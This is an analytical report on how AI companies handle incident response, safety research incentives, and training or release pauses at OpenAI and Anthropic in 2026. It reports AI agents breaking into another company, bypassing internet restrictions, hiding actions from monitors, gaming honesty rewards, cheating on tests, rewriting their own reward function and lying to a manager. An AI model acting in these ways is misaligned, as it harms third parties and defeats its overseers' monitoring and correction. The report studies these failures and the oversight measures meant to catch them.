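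OpenAI told the institute that it had on-call rotations across several functions, people assigned to lead a response, and thresholds for escalation. It therefore had most of the usual arrangements well before June 2026. But a rota doesn't guarantee that the person on duty will recognise a new kind of danger.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it had a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock. It said it could restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the previous year and had held at least one live emergency drill. Twelve hours might be acceptable for fixing a chatbot that flatters people, but it is very slow for stopping an agent that is attacking another company.

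The institute's entries on incident response for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't mention on-call cover. The institute also found no public frameworks for reporting serious incidents at these companies, but a company could have excellent engineers on call without publishing anything about them.

Z.ai and OpenAI described their own arrangements, but neither said how many safety alerts its staff receive, how many turn out to be real or how often responders stop something. Neither said whether the engineers who build a product take turns answering its safety alerts, so an outsider can't tell whether they would be called at night to deal with a bad release.

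## Which risks commercial incentives leave out

A company can learn from a failure only if someone notices it and the company survives long enough to use the lesson. Cruise corrected the fault that made its car drag a pedestrian, but by then it had lost the permits it needed to carry passengers. How well commercial incentives cover a risk therefore depends partly on whether customers would notice the failure and whether the company could recover from it.

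| Risk | Would customers notice? | Would the company survive to learn? | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Usually, if they can check the answer | Yes | Strong |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) | Yes if the result is embarrassing, no if the user wanted it | Usually | Moderate |
| Privacy leaks | Only if the victims find out | Usually, after some legal costs | Moderate |
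| Slow harm to users | Rarely, and some will enjoy the product more | Yes | Weak until somebody sues |
| Hidden misbehaviour by models | No | Yes if staff catch it early | Weak |
| Catastrophic misuse | Not until it happens | Perhaps not | Weak |

Commercial incentives most easily correct false answers. A customer who finds a wrong total in a spreadsheet complains right away, and the company can fix the problem and keep her business. Slow harm is much harder to correct this way because customers may like what is hurting them, as many did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

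A model can also misbehave in a way that looks like success to a manager who sees only the profit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, made a profitable trade on inside information and then gave its manager a false explanation.

Companies get almost no experience with catastrophic misuse because it is rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, a company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and its record will then look perfect. A very rich company might survive its first catastrophe and learn from it, but thousands of people might die.

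Most frontier developers have formal safety thresholds for catastrophic misuse, but Silva points out in *Whose Safety?* (2026) that most of their frameworks have none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Customers also have trouble noticing discrimination, because one rejected job applicant can't see how the software treated everybody else.

### What three companies published

If companies mostly study risks that affect their business, their published research should reflect this. Delaney and colleagues looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the companies' websites and a public archive of research papers, found 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the research area that fitted it best.

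They then considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. The last column summarizes their reasoning.

| Research area | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements) | 31 | Strong, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
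| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internals) | 19 | Indirect, because it helps with hiring and may lead to better models, but few customers see it |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Strong, because it opens up uses such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong, because governments increasingly ask for them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak for now, because limits on them could make agents less useful |
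| Honest AI | 3 | Strong if the methods work, because reliable answers sell |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | Weak, because any benefit is far off |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate, because it could help with privacy law |
| Model organisms (building models that misbehave in order to study them) | 1 | Weak or negative, because it could alarm people and create legal liability |
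| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed, because agents that cooperate are useful but blame for their failures is unclear |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Weak, because it has little publicity value and no regulation required it |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. Work in the largest area can improve both safety and sales. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots much more pleasant to use. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the methods in this area that were ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge.

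Commercial incentives alone explain the interpretability papers less well. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may matter more here than incentives all companies share.

Legal liability can discourage companies from studying model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness), which is more worrying than a lack of reward for the work. If a company builds a deceptive model and finds that its usual safety training doesn't fix it, a court might later ask why it sold similar models anyway. A company that never ran the experiment could say it didn't know, so its lawyers may prefer that it not run the experiment.

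None of the 80 papers was mainly about multi-agent safety. Two years later, OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, which shows how quickly a neglected subject can become urgent. The count of zero is a little unfair, because the search missed tests of cooperation between agents that DeepMind had published.

Counting papers gives a short note the same weight as two years of work. It also misses research that companies keep private, sometimes for good reasons. For example, an attacker could learn from a paper on robustness, so companies may do more robustness research than they publish.

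### What happens after release

The mapping study left out harm from products already in use. Ilan Strauss and his colleagues included it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers January 2020 to March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

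They also searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with high-risk uses and business risks. They split credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. On that basis, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered these areas.

Both figures are low, but the differences between topics are more informative. The rates below are the study's counts divided by its totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

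| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Effects on behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did and about misinformation a third as often. One would expect this if customers' complaints influence research, because a false answer annoys the person who paid for it, while misinformation mostly affects other people.

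Universities neglected effects on behaviour about as much as companies did, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation for the neglect. University researchers may lack the data, because the companies hold the records of what people say to chatbots and how often they come back. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but their keywords would miss a paper on "emotional reliance", which OpenAI's researchers were studying by the spring of 2025.

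Researchers found only four papers on moderating and filtering what models produce, although companies do this routinely. When companies don't publish this work, outsiders can't check it and rivals can't learn from it. Detailed records of harm could help somebody sue, which gives a company a reason to study a problem privately. Developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits at the time, yet the companies had published about two papers on the subject.

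Strauss and colleagues partly blame the gaps in companies' safety work on a concern with existential risk, which they think draws companies towards speculative dangers inside the model. Delaney and colleagues worry that companies neglect some of those dangers. The two complaints can be reconciled, because both groups found that companies concentrate on training and testing the model before release, where better safety often also means a better product. This focus leaves out slow harm to users and grave risks whose solutions don't yet give companies anything to sell.

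### Newer counts

Some of this has since changed. The earlier study found no papers on control, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the organisations working on it. Anthropic has tested lie detection on a set of dishonest models, and OpenAI has tested training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Delaney and colleagues had expected work on control to grow if outside researchers showed it was promising. They were more pessimistic about model organisms, though they thought Anthropic might be an exception.

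Still, most safety work is close to the product. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models by optimising their output, which most of the industry funds, and that 10 to 50 work on unlearning. It also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large developers it compared. These are rough figures from a review that spent about two hours on each entry.

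Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications by company up to 2025. A language model classified 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind by their titles. The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But Finke missed a separate Anthropic blog that carries much of its alignment research, and Anthropic had more products to write about by 2025. A commenter added that companies publish little of their work on frontier models, so safety's share of publications may barely reflect its share of effort.

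Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the safety papers, 94% rely on automated measurements and only 11% mention harm that affects society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Automated tests can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but they can't easily detect whether a lonely user has stopped seeing friends.

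Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies and better-resourced non-profits increasingly do the work of making models safe. That leaves a smaller share to universities, which might be expected to study what companies have no reason to. The more of the work companies do, the more their incentives determine which risks get attention.

### A commercially set level of safety

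*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, posted in September 2026 on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources), takes this reasoning further. It argues that a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. Outsiders who do the same kind of safety work may therefore only save the company money.

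Suppose every $10 million a company spends on capabilities earns it $15 million. Each $10 million it spends on safety earns less than the last, because the company does the most valuable safety work first.

| Block of safety work | Value to the company normally | Value after a public incident |
|---|---|---|
| First | $40 million | $80 million |
| Second | $30 million | $60 million |
| Third | $20 million | $40 million |
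| Fourth | $12 million | $24 million |
| Fifth | $8 million | $16 million |
| Sixth | $5 million | $10 million |

The company normally funds three blocks of safety work. If a charity pays for the first and publishes the results, the company funds only the second and third, and spends the $10 million it saved on capabilities. The total amount of safety work stays the same. If the charity instead funds research worth only $2 million to the company, it doesn't replace any company spending, because the company would never have paid for that research.

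A public incident makes safety more valuable to the company, which then funds five blocks. The post compares this to a thermostat. Visible warnings make companies and governments more worried, so they do more about safety, which leads to fewer warnings, and the worry fades. Even outside work that adds to the total may therefore achieve little in the long run, because it prevents the warnings that would have led to more effort later.

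The recommendation is to fund political advocacy, ways to verify treaties, and ambitious alignment research that companies have little reason to do. The argument has two acknowledged limits. People who care about catastrophic risk may do the same job better than those who only want good test scores, and some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interests require.

### How well the argument holds up

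The argument applies fully only if outside work is a close substitute for the company's own. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things. If company staff must adapt everything to their own systems, so that $10 million of outside work saves the company only $5 million, half of the money still adds to total safety spending. Work too impractical to use wouldn't replace any of the company's work, but it wouldn't make the company's models safer either.

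Companies in the same business also handle safety differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic led five of the six areas, while Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Such large differences suggest that the market does not push every company to the same level of safety, though this may be because the companies have different customers and therefore different commercial incentives.

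Clear cases of a company going beyond that level are hard to find. *Why AI safety should be for profit* cites Anthropic's refusal to remove safeguards when the US Secretary of War demanded it, with a $200 million contract at stake. The refusal looks like a sacrifice, but it may have reassured customers whose business was worth far more. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that the bet that customers and investors would reward safety has already failed. Because companies and outsiders both have to guess what a good reputation is worth, the "commercial level" can explain almost any decision after the fact.

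The money a company saves could speed up its other research, but probably not by much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. These shares are assumptions, though Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". If outside work replaced a fifth of the safety research, capability research would rise from 50% to 51% of computing power at most. In the model's baseline version, research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so capability research would speed up by about 1%. The post also describes this effect as small.

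Safety work done outside the company could do more damage by making a dangerous release acceptable to the company. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers will tolerate more risk than is good for society, but not unlimited risk. Suppose a company will release a model if the chance of a disaster is below 1%, while the public would want it below 0.1%. Research that cuts the risk from 2% to 0.9% then exposes the public to a 0.9% risk from a model that would otherwise not have been released. The research still helps if the company, or a less careful rival, would have released a similar model anyway.

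The comparison with a thermostat fits 2026 quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic both did more safety work after the summer's incidents, but the warnings OpenAI's own staff saw in May and June led to much less change than the public break-in did. Companies seem to respond to warnings that outsiders can see. A model that hides its misbehaviour gives no such warning, so it wouldn't lead to more safety spending however dangerous it became.

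Warnings also tend to come late. In Gan's model, safety research does the most good early, because the knowledge reduces every later danger. A company that waits for an incident before spending more on safety will probably do much of that research later, when it helps less.

The post's most controversial suggestion is that companies shouldn't adopt control techniques yet. While AI systems are still too weak to take over the world, the author would rather let alarming but survivable incidents happen, in the hope that governments respond. This would mean letting people get hurt to persuade others. It also requires knowing when the systems are about to become too dangerous, but the author admits not knowing when control should start and says that point "could be soon".

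### Whether everyday repairs help with graver risks

Many people who work on current models would reply that fixing everyday failures is good practice for fixing more serious ones. For example, a coding model might change a test so that its faulty program passes. Customers complain about this, so the company has a commercial reason to stop it. A model that cheats to get a high score may do something worse when it has more access. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite the function that determined its own reward. If both kinds of cheating have the same cause, a company that fixes the first for its customers may also make progress on the second.

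Everyday work also produces methods and experienced staff. Training a chatbot to resist hostile prompts can stop it from insulting a customer and from explaining how to make a weapon. Researchers can study hidden misbehaviour with monitoring tools that a company built to find ordinary bugs.

Some everyday methods appear to fail against hidden misbehaviour. Delaney and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which researchers trained models to be deceptive, and the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. In 2026, Anthropic's pre-release audits didn't predict that its models would break into real systems. An attempted fix could even teach a model to hide its cheating. Arb Research lists a 2025 OpenAI paper on monitoring misbehaviour whose title mentions "the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation".

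An experiment could test whether training a model to stop one kind of misbehavior also reduces another. Suppose two copies of a model cheat on 20% of coding tests and exceed their authority in 4% of unrelated tasks. Researchers train one copy to stop cheating, and its cheating rate falls to 2%. They then run both copies 1,000 times on unrelated tasks that weren't part of the training. The unchanged copy should exceed its authority about 40 times. The repair has carried over if the retrained copy does so about four times, but not if it also does so about 40 times.

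The researchers would have to repeat this with tasks that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. If the repaired copy behaves well only when it detects a test, the training has taught it to recognise tests.

Another approach is to have one team secretly plant a serious fault in a model and ask a second team to find it with the tools it uses for everyday failures. If the second team finds most of the faults across many trials, the tools are useful for more than product quality. The second team should also examine some models with no planted fault, because a team that reports a problem every time has given little evidence that its tools work.

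Very rare failures are harder to rule out. When a test finds no failures in n independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / n

so they would need three million clean runs to show that a model fails less than once in a million. Even that would only cover situations similar to the ones they tested.

Companies could also publish how often each model cheats before release and how many serious incidents it causes afterwards. Serious incidents are probably too rare to reveal a pattern soon, so experiments that deliberately plant faults in models would give an answer faster. But these experiments are a form of model organism research, and anyone who later sued a company could use a failure it had published as evidence.

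## Who stops a release or a training run

A company that takes safety seriously should sometimes hold back a model it could sell, or stop training one. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this several times in 2026. What prompts these decisions matters, because a company that waits for an incident acts only after someone has been hurt or hacked. A formal threshold, a bad test result or a worried chief executive can lead it to stop earlier.

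### GPT-4o's week of testing

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into about a week to launch the model in May. Some safety staff felt pressured to hurry, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the Post that they'd had enough time to finish, but that the schedule was tight and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams.

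The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis done after GPT-4o's launch found the model had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In a safety report published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion "medium", a level at which its policy allowed a release. If that rating was right, more time for testing wouldn't have changed the decision to release.

OpenAI adopted its formal policy five months before the launch, so it already had a release gate, and its staff ran the tests. But its leaders had picked the launch date before the testing. If staff find a serious flaw on the fifth day of a seven-day test, they have two days to fix it or persuade the chief executive to cancel the launch.

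### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI was much more willing to stop. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company let some of its staff use a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods, then paused access when the model failed in ways that the usual tests had missed. It built new tests from those failures. Pausing was a fairly easy decision because only insiders were using the model.

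The break-in at Hugging Face led to much more expensive pauses. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then had to clear each job before it could restart. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

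Meanwhile, staff were testing Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it slowed the model's development. It told the US government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI gives both the break-in and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down. According to Axios, it told reporters that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the break-in. The effects of the two causes can be partly separated. In its September account, OpenAI says that the two-week pause followed the break-in and gave it time to secure its training systems. The possible Critical rating explains the extra rules for Astra, which had to be kept in the strictest isolation and monitored whenever it used tools. Many Astra experiments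 had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI said this security work had caused "great cost and delays", but it didn't publish a figure. The large training run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August.

Four days later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

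Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had concluded that its safeguards were good enough, partly because Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, staff gave each model a very difficult task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

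This is fairly good evidence that Astra was safer than the model before it, but weaker evidence that it was safe enough, since 8.5% of the disguised requests still got past the model's own refusals and had to be stopped by OpenAI's other filters. The strength of the evidence from the perfect score on the second test also depends on the number of runs. If there were 300, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

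OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it held back some work on Astra, let the rest continue under new controls, and decided for itself which work to hold back. It didn't formally call the model Critical until the safeguards were nearly ready, so it arguably kept its promise, but the promise left it a lot of discretion.

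### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI reacted far more strongly than it did in June, when on-call staff let a similar run continue after an alert. It stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also gave up on training that model, even though the training had been correctly penalising this behaviour.

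OpenAI said it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Writing down assumptions like these makes it easier to decide when to stop. If the argument for continuing depends on an assumption that turns out to be false, staff can justify stopping without showing that anyone was in danger.

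Stopping the run still took too long. It should have ended automatically, and when it didn't, staff weren't sure whether to end it themselves. Somebody stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If it was a top-priority alert, that was five times OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on the day of the incident. OpenAI ordered the wider pause somewhat later, so most of its models were idle for less time. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws before resuming training.

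Outsiders have had little chance to check OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

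On 28 September, during the pause and one day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*, explains that internal tests had found the model wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for this quality, so a newer model isn't necessarily better behaved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

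This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a product that was about to launch. The model hadn't harmed a customer, and OpenAI could have delayed the disappointment until after the conference.

However, OpenAI had other models to sell, and a company with only one product would have found the same decision much harder. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, while it was still keeping its most capable models out of training, and advertised it as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. It released GPT-6.1 Terra in late October and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

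In August, just the possibility of a Critical cybersecurity rating held up a model for weeks. By November, OpenAI had given that rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and to GPT-6.2 Sol, which it sells for everyday work, and had launched both with tighter limits on risky cyber requests. Those limits also block some legitimate security research.

### When Anthropic moved its product engineers

Anthropic made its biggest demand on its product teams in the spring of 2026, when it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and the teams stopped developing most new features.

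Accounts differ on when the teams were reassigned. Anthropic says in its post of 31 August that its security team began directing the effort in early April, and that most of the reassigned teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic didn't start looking for the incidents it disclosed in July until that month, after OpenAI had disclosed its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes the reassignment in the present tense, next to the pauses that followed those incidents, so a reader would naturally conclude that the incidents caused it. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic introduces its post as a description of changes from the past month.

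If Anthropic's dates are right, the incidents therefore can't have caused the reassignment. Anthropic attributes it to a forecast, saying that Claude Mythos Preview had become valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to steal, and that its own staff were using so many autonomous agents that its old access controls no longer worked. Anthropic is the only source for these dates, and it has an interest in appearing to have planned ahead rather than reacted to the incidents. But its reasons make commercial sense, since a thief who copied a model's weights would take the company's most valuable asset.

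Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, so engineers who wanted to build features again had a good reason to finish the security work. If the posting had lasted a fixed three months, they could have just waited. The criteria may also have tempted some teams to do just enough to pass.

Two other interruptions at Anthropic came before the incidents. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to win a reward for honesty, so they discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was creating new ones faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own private reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking.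 Staff had to re-certify every repaired environment before using it in another training run.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped training in its riskier environments for several weeks. On 14 August, when some of these narrower pauses were probably already under way, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be required if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is compatible with the narrower pauses, but together they suggest that Anthropic stopped the training because of the incidents rather than its formal risk assessment.

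Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses at both companies to an open letter about pacing AI development. Many Anthropic employees and some of the company's leaders had signed it. Both companies' accounts emphasized the incidents much more than the letter, though the letter may have made a pause easier to defend.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

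Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models. In April the company had mostly interrupted its products, but this time it also slowed down the next model.

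Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards and limited internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei called such delays costly, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so its customers already had new models.

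Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. The actual loss may be less than six weeks, because smaller research projects continued and better security might prevent later interruptions.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the training start, so they can't check that the delay took place. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which said the company had chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

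The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because investors could sue over a false statement. It also shows that Anthropic made the decision before it listed its shares, not in response to anything that happened in November. But the prospectus described the delay as protection against theft, while Amodei's essay also mentioned alignment. Theft would hurt Anthropic's business directly, so the delay was at least partly in its commercial interest.

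Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some funds had to buy the stock because an index company was adding it to its global indexes at the close of trading, and careful investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though it doesn't suggest that they minded it either.

A voluntary delay is weak because the company decides when it has done enough. Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it couldn't. If Anthropic gave its training calendar in advance to outside evaluators working inside the company, they could at least confirm later whether the dates had moved.

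Amodei made a similar choice in the summer of 2022, before Anthropic had any formal policy, when he decided not to release the first version of Claude. He wanted to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Time estimates that Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

### Whether specialists can object safely

Executives can act on a concern only if somebody raises it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

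Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its review, wrote that the company told him verbally and without details that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked company secrets. He denied doing so. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang, who warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

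OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, which gives no details of the breach.

OpenAI and the researchers agree that the firings had something to do with sharing information, but they disagree about whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have and whether OpenAI used this as a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Nobody outside the company can check either account. OpenAI also fired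 two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, one of them from its superalignment team, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. It wasn't clear then what they were accused of leaking.

The firings could discourage other staff from speaking frankly with outside evaluators even if OpenAI's account is true. Suppose a researcher with $2 million in unvested shares thinks there is a 1% chance that a frank conversation with an evaluator will get her fired. Her expected loss is $20,000. If three colleagues lose their jobs and she can't find out what they did wrong, she might raise her estimate to 5%, which makes her expected loss $100,000. She gains nothing personally from being frank, so she will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by explaining exactly what its staff may share, without discussing the three cases.

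Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. It hasn't so far, and has since agreed to let METR and three other organisations study its models from inside the company. But the organisations will depend on employees who are willing to talk to them.

However, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns at about the same time as it fired the three. It therefore seems possible for researchers to stop a model by objecting internally. Taking a concern outside the company, even to an evaluator the company has invited in, looks riskier.

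Many employees were still worried in November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises Axios's interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. They worried that reinforcement learning was teaching models to cheat, and that the most advanced models gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some feared that executives would put profit first.

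Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back releases even when this was expensive. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these worries are among thousands of employees. The report came out six days before Amodei announced the training delay, but the prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month earlier.

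### Which decisions depended on a policy

Neither company usually names who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes it, so "leaders" in the table is partly an inference.

| Decision | Trigger | Who decided | How long | Known cost | Likely without a formal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Leadership choice | Dario Amodei | More than three months | Probably billions of dollars | Yes, there was no policy |
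| OpenAI launches GPT-4o on schedule, 2024 | Launch date | OpenAI's leaders | About a week of testing | Stress for staff | Yes, perhaps with less testing |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April 2026 | Faults found by staff | Anthropic's leaders | About a month | Not disclosed | Probably |
| Anthropic redirects 150 product engineers, from April 2026 | Forecast of security risks | Security team, with leaders' support | Mostly over by early summer | Most new features | Probably |
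| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Incident | OpenAI's leaders | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Large, but no figure | Probably |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Formal threshold | OpenAI's leaders | 27 days from warning to release | Delayed research and release | Can't tell |
| Anthropic pauses tests and risky training, summer 2026 | Incidents | Anthropic's leaders | Several weeks, longer for some | Not disclosed | Probably |
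| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | Incident that broke a safety case | OpenAI's leaders | Up to 11 days | One abandoned model | Can't tell |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test result | OpenAI's leaders, after researchers objected | Permanent, with a successor 50 days later | A planned launch | Can't tell |
| Anthropic delays its next model, autumn 2026 | Leadership choice | Anthropic's leaders | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Probably |

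The pauses after break-ins would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in public, and carrying on as normal would have risked a second attack, lost customers and lawsuits. Anthropic's repairs in the spring also served its own interests, because faulty training produces worse models and weak security makes theft more likely. No policy required the six-week delay either. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause.

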